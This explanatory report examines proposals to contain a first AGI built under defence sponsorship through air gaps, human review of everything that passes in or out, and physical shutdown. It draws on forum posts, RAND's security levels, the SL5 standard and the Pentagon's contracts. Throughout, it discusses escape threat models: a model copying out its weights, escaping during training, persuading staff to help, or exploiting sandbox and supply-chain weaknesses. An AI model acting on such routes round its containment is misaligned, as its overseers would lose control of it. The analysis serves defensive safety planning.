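# Containing a first artificial general intelligence built under defence sponsorship: isolated networks, manual transfer of information and physical shutdown

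## What the proposal says and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Some writers on AI safety expect a military or government project to build the first AGI, probably in a hurry and before anyone can guarantee that it will do what its makers want. They propose containing the system by keeping it off all networks, having people carry all information in and out, and ensuring that someone can always cut the power or destroy the hardware.

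Intelligence agencies already keep computers off the internet, and factories already have emergency stops. The proposal is new in applying such measures to a machine that may be as clever as the people guarding it.

### The terms

Writers on defence have long used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they mean different things by it. In 1997 Gubrud told a conference, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, that artificial general intelligence had implications well beyond the Pentagon's plans for future war. Zweibelson, writing for Marine Corps University Press, treats AGI as another name for superintelligence, which usually means AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. In Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA, the defence policy law passed in December 2025, the US Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee on AI that may "approach or achieve"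 AGI, but did not define the term. Containment that would hold a system about as able as its keepers might not hold one far more able, and a writer who says AGI cannot be contained may really be talking about superintelligence.

Containment, also called boxing or confinement, means limiting what an AI system can affect by restricting its surroundings. Unlike alignment, which is the attempt to give a system goals that its makers would endorse, containment does not require the keepers to know the system's goals. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy argue in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) that a prudent team would test an AGI before using it, but that testing a system of human ability or better may itself be dangerous, so the team needs a container in which to run the test. Containment in this sense is a laboratory tool for studying a system that people do not yet trust, and it leaves open what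 they do with the system afterwards.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the systems outside it. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) requires that the two sides have no physical connection and that data cross between them only manually, under human control. In Shirey's example, a person carries a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. Manual transfer, meaning that information moves only by a person's deliberate act, is therefore part of the definition of an air gap, and without it the isolated computer would be of no use.

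American government usage gives "air gap" a second meaning that suits AI rather better. The glossary maintained by NIST, the US standards agency, defines a system's *logical perimeter* as including everyone who receives its output without a reliable human review, and uses "air gap" for the place where that review happens. By this definition, a computer with no network connection whose answers go straight to a hundred analysts has all of them inside its perimeter. Whether the computer is connected to a network matters less than whether a reviewer decides which output may reach its readers.

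Physical shutdown means stopping a system by cutting its power or destroying its hardware. Typing a command does not count, because the software that would carry it out may not be trustworthy. *The AGI Containment Problem*, by Babcock and colleagues, argues that an air gap alone is not sufficient and that powering a system down may not always be enough.

### Keeping spies out and keeping the system in

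Governments isolate computers mainly to stop outsiders from getting at what is on them, whereas containment is meant to stop an AI from reaching people outside. The same locked room can serve both purposes, so it is easy to assume that a project with excellent security has also contained its AI.

Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had put a model based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading system, on a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies. A senior Microsoft executive said it was the first time a major large language model had run fully separated from the internet. The agencies wanted help with a growing mass of classified material, but worried that data might leak or be hacked. The air gap addresses that worry, but it contains the model only by keeping it off the public internet. The arrangement still places the model next to secrets and in front of analysts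 who act on its answers, where a cautious operator would not want a system it doubted. This hardly mattered with GPT-4, but it would matter a great deal with an AGI of unknown goals, even though the security accreditation would look the same.

This kind of isolation has since become an industry, sold as a way to keep spies out. Fortune (2026) described a handful of infrastructure companies that let American defence and intelligence agencies use commercial AI without giving up secrecy. One founder, Nicolas Chaillan, put the market at about $2 billion.

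A power switch, by contrast, may stop a misbehaving system but is no use against a thief who has already copied the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, wants protection against both Chinese espionage and the AI itself, and he argues for each in a different chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his essay series from June 2024. To guard against espionage, AGI researchers in *IV. The Project* submit to extreme vetting and constant monitoring and work from a SCIF, a room that the government has approved for handling secrets. *IIIc. Superalignment* calls an air-gapped cluster of computers "the first layer of defense" against a superintelligence that tries to copy itself out and do damage in the world, but adds that such defences are not foolproof.

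A project that fails to keep spies out has in effect also failed to contain its system, because a thief can run a stolen copy of the weights anywhere, without the project's reviewers or shutdown switch. But keeping every spy out would not ensure that the project's own staff could control the system.

### A Manhattan Project with ordinary computer security

The proposal took shape partly on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, posted there by April 2014, opens with a scenario set in 2040, in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, joins the US National Science Foundation and the European Research Council to fund a programme to produce a superhuman intelligence in three years. The funders call safety a critical element, but the project relies on traditional computer security because its managers have judged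 that provably safe designs cannot be ready in time. Two of the three sponsors are civilian, so this is only partly a defence project. The post compares the project to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

The proposal rests on an argument about timing. Many on the forum feared that an AI would use each improvement to itself to make further ones, and soon far surpass human ability. According to the post, the AI would need to be able to change its own code, have the time, data and hardware to do so, and be intelligent enough to make changes that work. Its keepers can restrict its access to the code and resources directly. The post argues that the intelligence will probably develop slowly, since the first working version of any technology tends to be slow, fragile and poor. On this view, the first AGI will resemble the Chicago Pile, the modest reactor of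 1942, more than the Trinity bomb test of 1945. A large project helps further, because a system that took enormous resources and many clever people to build would have to be extremely capable to improve on their work and also get past their security.

If that is right, people will be able to study AGIs safely behind barriers for perhaps several years, though the author is explicit that the barriers work only for AIs within a certain range of ability. Most of the measures are familiar. The project runs the AI in a sandbox, an enclosed software environment that the AI cannot alter. It strictly controls copies of the source code and monitors that code, and a failsafe freezes all computation if too much of the code changes too fast. The author is more tentative about information, and suggests that a person might have to approve all data before it enters, with the AI switched off during loading.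 The project might also let no information out, and give the AI only tests that people had written beforehand.

That covers human approval of data and, by implication, a system cut off from outside networks. It does not quite cover physical shutdown, because the failsafe is an automatic freeze and the post describes no one standing ready to cut the power.

The author wants containment so that researchers can run experiments. They could set traps to catch malicious behaviour, test how well they can read an AI's reasoning, and learn how far self-modification weakens the limits they have imposed. Containment would give them time to learn what safety requires, but the author concedes that things get "a lot harder" once people want to use the systems. For that stage, the post offers little beyond more of the same protocols, combined with an oracle, an AI that may affect the world only by answering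 questions.

One reader objected that human-level AI might be reachable only through a system that improves itself, in which case the safe period for study would never occur, or would pass before anyone noticed it. This seems the most damaging objection to the post as written, because everything else in it depends on that period. Another reader doubted that a military or a company would favour a slow and careful researcher, since militaries have enemies and companies have competitors. The author answered that a government effort would work hard to stop its source code from leaking, "which is already a degree of safety", and would pay for any security that did not slow it down much. This answer conflates two purposes of isolation, because stopping leaks limits how many groups can run the system but does not make the people inside the building any safer from it.

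In a friendlier reply, one reader pointed out that engineers often make things safe by leaving parts out. A nuclear reactor, for example, cannot explode like a bomb chiefly because it lacks the parts a bomb needs. The author improved the scheme by applying this idea to procedure. If "let the AI out" or "give it more hardware" is not among the permitted outcomes of a phase of the project, it is harder for anyone to decide on it.

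### The AI as an untrusted component

A more detailed version appeared on the same forum in 2022, in a long comment by a pseudonymous user. The discussion had asked for principles to build into an AI that carries out a single limited task without destroying the world. Most people described properties of the AI's own mind, but this commenter described properties of everything around it. The method came from safety engineering, which aims to make a whole system safe although some of its parts are not, and the commenter treated the AGI as one of the unsafe parts. On this view, engineers should assume that the AGI is hostile even if they believe they have aligned it, because the proof of alignment may contain a mistake, the hardware may be defective, or the operators may misuse the AGI.

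The commenter's proposed AGI runs fixed code that it can neither read nor change. It keeps no lasting memory, so a loss of power erases whatever it has worked out. People give it the material they think is relevant to a problem, and it has to request anything more. Separate, much simpler equipment holds every incoming and outgoing message until somebody approves it. The commenter concedes that this is slow, but intends it to be. Companies already treat staff on highly confidential projects in much the same way.

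Strictly speaking, this is not an air gap, because a cable with a checkpoint on it still runs to the machine. Under Shirey's definition, an air gap has no cable. The human review does fit the meaning given in the American government glossary, provided the review is reliable.

Under the proposal, the AGI draws power through equipment it does not control, with manual switches in several places and a remote cut-off that nobody can reverse. After an unexpected outage, the AGI stays off until a person restores its supply, even if the rest of the building has power again. Simple monitoring devices also cut the power automatically when they detect something odd, such as a strange pattern of electricity use or a sensor that stops reporting. People can always pull the switch themselves, but the commenter does not count on them to be quick enough. In normal use, the AGI receives a problem, returns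 a solution and then loses power, and no copy of it runs for long.

Lastly, if the AGI offers a plan and adds that humans could not understand it, the operators should reject it and ask for one they can follow, as a design review board would with a human engineer. They should choose a solution they can check, even when an uncheckable one would be better. This may be the most demanding part of the comment, since it asks people to turn down exactly the results they built the machine to produce, and no equipment can make that decision for them.

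### The assumption about hardware

The commenter says this picture assumes that AGI will not run on general-purpose computers and will need rare, specialised machines that cost billions to design. If so, governments can regulate those machines as they regulate parts for long-range missiles, and only the largest companies and the most powerful states will own any. Stealing or releasing the AGI would make little sense, because the thief would have nothing to run it on. As evidence, the commenter cites the specialised AI chips that Google and several smaller firms were developing. The alternative the commenter describes is an AGI that runs on an old laptop at home.

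Today's AI matches neither description. The commenter was right that the leading models run on specialised chips, many thousands of them, in very expensive data centres. But these chips are ordinary commercial products that manufacturers sell in great numbers and cloud companies rent out by the hour, and the same chip can run different firms' models. For the intelligence agencies' version of GPT-4, for example, Microsoft set up a model from the same family as the public one on a separate cloud. Several developers also publish their weights for anyone to download, and people run the smaller models on laptops.

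AGI could still need more exotic hardware, but recent progress gives little reason to expect it. Models have grown far more able on the same broad kind of chip, and engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The human brain is specialised, so it does not settle the question, but it weighs little more than a kilogram and runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that general intelligence does not always need a giant installation.

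If an AGI can run on ordinary chips, reviewers can still read its output and operators can still switch it off, but the commenter can no longer assume that a stolen copy would be useless. Aschenbrenner assumes the opposite. In Situational Awareness he calls the weights "literally a copy of superintelligence", which a rival state could take and run. If he is right, secrecy has to provide much of the protection that the commenter expected from rare hardware.

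### Where the defence contractors come in

The 2014 forum post describes a research programme funded by public agencies, and the 2022 comment describes very large companies and powerful nations whose discoveries become state secrets. Neither mentions defence contractors. Aschenbrenner's text is the closest one that does. He expects some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, though he doubts it will involve outright nationalisation. He thinks the leading AI companies, the big cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture, "via defense contracting or similar", and that the companies might come to have a relationship with the Pentagon like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

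Aschenbrenner also proposes a true air gap, which the forum comment lacks, and a rule that sensitive steps need sign-off from many people. He mentions physical shutdown only in an aside, citing the former Google chief Eric Schmidt's view that people should unplug the computers once AI agents talk to each other in a language humans cannot understand. Later work on government projects has moved towards listing organisational safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for example, draws seven from interviews with experts and takes no position on whether centralising the work is wise.

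No published text seems to combine defence contractors with all three safeguards. The crash programme and the idea of studying an unsafe AGI behind barriers come from the 2014 post, the separate control of power from the 2022 comment, and the contractors and the air-gapped cluster from Aschenbrenner. The commenter would restrain AGI permanently, as a tool that people switch on for one problem at a time. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants the air gap as a margin for error while alignment research catches up, and would relax it as confidence in that research grows. He also expects military need to force systems into less controlled settings fairly quickly. Until then, he suggests, the military should keep its superintelligence in an isolated laboratory and deploy only the more limited weapons it designs there.

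## Whether a defence project would build the first AGI

A sponsor can isolate, review and switch off only a system it holds, so the proposal depends heavily on who trains the first AGI and where. As of late 2026, private companies build the strongest known AI models, and the US military pays to use them. The argument that a state would have to build the first AGI predates this situation, and later events have weakened its reasoning about money the most.

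### Why AGI might need a state

A crash programme works only on a problem that managers can divide up. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, call this divisibility the problem's "surface area". In their example, the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists could split the work into parts, such as enrichment and metallurgy, for large teams to work on in parallel. Levin and Maas thought AGI research might reach a similar point, which they call the runway, when the main theoretical breakthroughs have been made and a massive engineering effort could produce AGI within a few years.

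Levin and Maas judged that a sprint to AGI would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector" and that only a few of the richest countries could afford it. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of American GDP, a share equal to roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. By comparison, the Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year to build.

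That was reasonable to believe in 2020, but several American technology companies now spend that much or more in a single year, mostly on data centres. Levin and Maas also suggested a way to tell whether the runway was in sight. No AI laboratory then had even a few billion dollars a year, and they reasoned that Silicon Valley would be investing far more if anyone could make a convincing case that AGI was within reach. Investors have since put in far more, so by that test the field may well be on the runway, with companies paying for the sprint.

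Even if the argument holds, a government might secretly support private firms and spread the work over many places instead of using a single guarded site, since computing needs less concentrated infrastructure than physics experiments do. Levin and Maas liken a sprint to the Manhattan Project because of its funding and urgency. States can also misjudge when to start. DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which Levin and Maas describe as a pursuit of what people would now call AGI. The agency had only a primitive idea of what that would require.

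Other reasons for a state project, unrelated to cost, have held up better. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect model weights from a determined foreign state without government help. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official concerned about who would hold power, argues in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that a "Manhattan-scale project", or even nationalisation, may become necessary if AGI threatens the constitutional order. These are reasons for a government to take over work that companies have begun, possibly quite late, but they give no reason to think a government would reach AGI first.

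A secret project ahead of the companies is conceivable, but it would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and would have to compete with the companies for both. The Pentagon's public fight in 2026 over the terms on which it could use a commercial model is also evidence against such a project, because the Pentagon would have had little reason to fight if it owned a better model.

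### The Commission's "Manhattan Project-like program"

The best-known official call for a state-backed effort came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its first recommendation in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second condition describes something close to superintelligence.

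Despite the name, the Commission asked for broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, not for a new Los Alamos. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI-related items a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, so that suppliers would fill those orders first. The recommendation covers speed, money and supply, but not isolating the system, testing it or being able to stop it.

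The commissioners approved the whole report unanimously, according to Cleveland (2024) in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, but the vote covered 32 recommendations on subjects from biotechnology to Hong Kong, so it is weak evidence of support for this one. *Questions unasked and unanswered* found the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" nowhere else in the 800-page report, despite its detailed section on AI competition with China, and says the passage reads like an insertion. If so, the recommendation shows that the idea had become respectable in Washington, but is poor evidence that anyone there had worked out whether a state project was needed. Congress instead enacted the much more modest Pentagon committee on AGI in the FY2026 NDAA.

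### How a government could take charge

The simplest route is for the government to pay a company, as the Commission wanted. If the company refuses, the main instrument is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein, a law professor, explains how far the Act might reach in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), written in February, the day after Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

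The Act's least controversial power lets the government require a supplier to fill its order before anyone else's. Agencies do this regularly, including for software. A second power goes much further, letting the president require a capable company to accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as national defence demands. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War, but presidents have used it very little since. The Biden administration used a separate part of the Act, which covers gathering information, when it ordered AI companies to report on their training runs and safety tests. The Trump administration rescinded that order in January 2025.

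The Act's allocation power is the one that could produce a state monopoly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that a government might use it to claim so much computing power that nobody outside the official project could train a leading model. The government would not need to own any AI companies. The Act's wording seems to permit this use of the power, but lawyers dispute whether it would work in practice, particularly without approval from Congress or the courts.

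Much of the legal argument is about whether the government wants something a company already sells. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a respectable case when it asks for an existing model on different contract terms, since the Act's language on allocation is so broad. Forcing a company to retrain a model is harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some federal agencies believe they can compel a company to make things it does not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, replies that Congress would have clearly granted that power if it had meant to. The regulations also let companies turn down orders for items they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A company might also object on free-speech grounds, arguing that its choices in training a model are a form of expression.

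The government could impose an air gap from the first day if a company built a new system to its specification, but its legal position is weakest when it tries to compel that work. Its position is strongest when it wants quick access to a finished commercial model. It would not need to compel a willing contractor, and the threat of an order may be enough to make a company willing. As Rozenshtein points out, Hegseth did not need to win in court if the prospect of an order changed the company's behaviour.

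The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), the last extension ran to 30 September 2026, though a few provisions are permanent. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reported that President Trump invoked the Act again on 22 October to expand oil production and refining, so the White House evidently treats it as still in force. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would bar presidents from using these powers to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market for more than a year, with one possible extension of 180 days. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. If that limit applied to AI chips,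 a government could control their distribution in the civilian market for about eighteen months at most, whereas the Manhattan Project took about three and a half years.

### What the Pentagon has bought instead

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced that eight companies would put their technology on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several mainly sell chips or cloud computing, but together the eight can supply everything a commercial model needs to run on a classified network. The department wants several suppliers to avoid being locked in to one. It also reported that 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its official AI platform, and had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents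 in five months.

This is a plan for using AI as widely as possible, and some officers want to go further. Sean Lavelle, a Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, assumes that companies will build AGI and the military must be ready for it. Lavelle wants satellite links that can send data from every flight, patrol and submarine mission to an American data centre within seconds, and warns that any unit without them "will not benefit directly from AGI". Military users with those expectations would be very frustrated by an AGI behind a manual checkpoint.

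The Pentagon has published little about the terms. Warren (2026), a US senator, complained in a July letter to Hegseth that it had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text and an account of how the Pentagon tests one company's model against another's.

OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026, updated 2 March) that it will supply its models only through the cloud and will not install them on devices in the field. OpenAI runs the safeguards around the model, which it calls the "safety stack", and can update the classifiers that check for forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearances help the government on site, and cleared safety and alignment researchers stay involved. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" but rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It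 also forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law or policy requires human control. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

If these terms work as OpenAI describes them, people outside the chain of command can see something of how the military uses the model. That helps, because a sponsor working in secret could relax its own rules without anyone noticing. But the safeguards mostly concern what people do with the model, while containment concerns what the model might do by itself. OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to end the contract, which would not necessarily stop the model. A researcher at the company, writing in a personal capacity in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, argued that the real test of the deal would be the safeguards OpenAI went on to build, and that secrecy makes abuse much harder to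 detect. Warren also asks in her letter whether the May agreement with OpenAI kept the February wording.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth met with the company on 24 February 2026 and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, the department would exclude it as a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it.

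Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The administration went ahead with the supply-chain designation but had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act, Lawfare reported. Because the department relied on two statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found one designation unlawful and called the government's actions retaliation for the company's public criticism. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September. The vote was two to one. The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to see a security risk in relying on Claude, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).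 Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The most useful part of the affair for containment is a set of technical facts that Lin's order treats as undisputed. Anthropic hands over a finished model and then has no access to it. The company cannot read what military users type into the model, and it cannot disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation, as the department had feared. The model does not change on its own, and an update means replacing it with a newly trained one. The department and the cloud providers test each new model before it goes into use, without Anthropic's supervision. The special government version includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions at the centre of the dispute.

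Once a model like this is on a military network, the sponsor and its cloud provider hold every practical control over that copy. The sponsor could impose strict containment without asking the maker, but the maker could only ask for it in the contract. Since January 2026, Pentagon policy has required every contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use". A clause requiring a person to review everything an AGI produced would conflict with that policy because it would restrict lawful use. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power".

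### Three arrangements and what each leaves to the sponsor

A defence project to build AGI could be arranged in quite different ways. One is a government laboratory, where public employees would train the system on a site the state controls. Only this arrangement gives the sponsor control of all three safeguards from the start. The laboratory could keep the computers off outside networks during and after training, appoint its own reviewers and station someone at the power supply. It could also know where every copy of the weights was, provided its security held. No government laboratory is publicly known to be training models to match the companies' best, and one that tried would probably have to hire many of the same people and buy the same chips.

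A contractor building to order is closer to what the Commission proposed and to the joint venture Aschenbrenner expects. The sponsor then has only the safeguards it writes into the contract and can inspect. It might require the company to train the system at an isolated site, deliver all the weights and keep no copies. But if the work takes place in the contractor's own data centre, the contractor's staff will be the ones on hand to switch off the power. The contractor would also probably start from code and earlier models it had developed for commercial customers on ordinary connected systems.

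Most of the AI the Pentagon has bought so far consists of commercial models installed on military networks. Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 was an early case, and OpenAI has since put a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The sponsor can isolate the installed copy, decide who may pass information to and from it, and cut its power, with the cloud provider's help if the provider owns the hardware. But it has no control over what happens before delivery. By then the company has trained the model on its own computers and tested it, often with access to tools and the internet, and may have sold it to millions of people. An air gap set up at delivery also can't prevent an earlier escape. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control before its training is complete, by copying its weights off the company's machines.

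Physical shutdown also does not stop copies held elsewhere. A soldier could destroy every chip in a classified data centre while the same weights, or closely related ones, kept running on the developer's servers. For an office assistant this hardly matters, and a spare copy is useful. If someone had decided that an AGI was too dangerous to leave running, the order to stop it would have to go to the company and everyone else who held the weights.

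Governments may not remain just customers of AI companies. Levin and Maas expected states to lose interest in openness and cooperation quite suddenly once they believed a sprint to AGI could succeed. A government that came to believe this in the next few years would probably take over a company's work in progress rather than start from nothing. It could then train the next model behind an air gap, but to contain the model it had taken over, it would first have to locate all the copies.

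## Keeping the system off outside networks

The official American definition of an air gap, in a glossary from CISA (2020), the US cybersecurity agency, is essentially the same as Shirey's. An air gap always lies between two particular systems, so a computer can be air-gapped from the internet and still share a network with thousands of government employees. Judging how well an installation contains a model requires knowing what else is on the model's side of the gap.

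### What an air gap removes and what it leaves

Without an outside connection, nobody elsewhere can log in to the computer, including foreign spies and engineers at the company that made the model. An AGI on the computer also could not email anyone, rent computing power from a cloud company or copy its weights to a server abroad unless a person carried something out for it.

An isolated system also stops receiving automatic updates, so administrators have to download every fix elsewhere and install it by hand. TechTarget's *air gapping* lists this among the reasons that air gaps are disappearing from ordinary organisations. A team studying an AGI might welcome the inconvenience, because no supplier could remotely change the software after the team had tested it.

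A system cut off from outside networks still depends on people, power and equipment from outside. Technicians go in to replace failed chips and repair the cooling, electricity comes from a power station, and new equipment arrives by lorry. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that AI data centres depend on some components made in China. Attackers have breached isolated industrial systems before. ABC-CLIO's *Air Gapping* gives the Stuxnet virus, which attacked centrifuges in Iran, as the most famous case.

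An air gap leaves in place whatever the system contained when its operators isolated it, including any hidden hardware flaws, the model's goals and everything the model learned in training. Today's language models learn from a large part of the public internet, so a model that has never been connected to a network can still contain a great deal of information about the outside world.

An air gap is most useful against a system that tries to copy itself out over a network, which is the danger Aschenbrenner had in mind, but it does little against a system that persuades one of the people in charge of it to help.

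### How a sandbox differs

A sandbox restricts a program through software, without physically separating machines. The official American definition, which NIST's *Sandbox* reproduces, describes a controlled environment that prevents potentially malicious software from accessing any system resources except those it is authorised to use. A sandboxed program usually runs on the same processor and disks as programs outside the sandbox. Its operators may also let it use a shared service, such as a library of software packages, that internet-connected machines use too. Its isolation therefore depends on correct permissions and on the software that enforces them, whereas a permissions error cannot physically connect an air-gapped computer to a network.

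Developers like sandboxes because they are cheap. A company can create thousands in a few minutes and delete them afterwards, whereas an air gap needs separate machines and, in serious cases, a separate building. When an AI company says it tested a model in isolation, it often means that it ran the model in a sandbox.

Some organisations use the term "logical air gap" for separating data by encryption and user permissions. The physical connection remains, so this is not an air gap under the official definition. A project can also run each experiment in its own sandbox inside an air-gapped site. If a sandbox fails, the program inside it may reach the site's other computers but still has no route to the internet.

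### RAND's five security levels

How strong the isolation must be depends on who is trying to breach it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. RAND's researchers defined the levels after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Much subsequent work on protecting advanced models uses this scale.

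| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
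| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The weights sit on a completely isolated network |

Only SL5, the highest level, requires complete isolation. It also requires supervision for everyone who enters, protection equal to that for the most sensitive American intelligence, and eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. Security takes priority over keeping the system running, so staff could not plug in an outside device even to fix an urgent fault. RAND exempted models in production use from full isolation because customers need access to them, and said that protecting those models to the same standard would need more research.

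RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

The experts agreed on what the two lowest levels should contain but disagreed widely about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operations. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. SL5 is best understood as an informed guess about what might work. Under RAND's definition, a system qualifies if it "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by leading states.

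RAND's study covers only the theft, copying or imitation of model weights, so a network could meet every SL5 requirement while running a model with dangerous goals.

### Progress towards the highest level

Some of the same researchers later wrote in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a capable state's best efforts. They thought such a facility was unlikely without US government support. The White House took up part of this idea in its 2025 AI Action Plan. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reported that the plan called for military and intelligence data centres secure enough to resist the most capable states.

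The plan also called for technical standards for such sites. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) announced a July 2026 workshop on the subject, with an agenda that included talks on a new SL5 standard and a RAND standard for SL3. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a first NIST draft published the same month, compares AI data centres with older scientific supercomputers and looks for gaps in their security.

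The SL5 standard is the most detailed of these efforts. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with security engineers from the leading AI companies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 as *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on whatever takes longest to arrange, such as buildings and specialised chips.

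A defence sponsor would have some advantages here. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough, and suggest that classified contracts or new laws may be necessary. They also mention encryption equipment and a trusted supply of chips that only the government and its contractors can obtain. But a sponsor would still face a shortage of suitable AI chips, because those on sale lack some of the protections the draft requires and designing new ones takes years.

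### What the building would look like

Public plans start from the SCIF, a government-approved facility for handling secrets. Aschenbrenner wants AGI researchers to work in SCIFs. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes them as having thick concrete walls and armed guards, with some built underground. Staff leave phones, cameras and fitness trackers outside. Managers divide the work between laboratories so that few people see more than one part of it. An AGI project would probably also have to check that every computer in the building was made from trustworthy parts.

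The division of knowledge protects research know-how, which an air gap does little to protect. Know-how does not sit in a single file, and a researcher can give away some of it in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach from weights to this know-how. For containment, such a leak could matter as much as a stolen copy of the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues adapt the government's rules for SCIFs to data centres. Their secure areas have no windows unless a safety code requires them, and visitors enter through a small chamber with two sets of interlocking doors. Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and one of them must escort anyone without that clearance. Shielding stops the equipment's radio emissions from leaving the building, and separate power equipment keeps information from leaking through the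 electricity supply. All the computers connect by cable, and staff remove or disable any wireless parts.

The internal network has two tiers, both cut off from outside networks. It can join several buildings, even in different cities, through encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw. The inner tier consists of smaller "weight enclaves", which hold the most powerful models and run only code that staff have tested and signed. Each enclave occupies a single site. AI models may write and run their own research experiments, but only in confined environments in the outer tier.

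Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped, but code and requests pass between them and the outer network through a controlled connection, so they are not air-gapped by the strict definition. They rely on hardware that limits how much data can leave an enclave, which works because a model's weights are far larger than the text it writes. In 2024 RAND put the weights of a frontier model at terabytes. At an illustrative rate of one megabit per second, sending out one terabyte would take about three months, but the same connection could carry as much text as five thousand people could read.

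RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them very useful with almost no drawbacks, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. Even a limit that worked perfectly would only keep a copy of the AGI from getting out, not a short piece of harmful advice.

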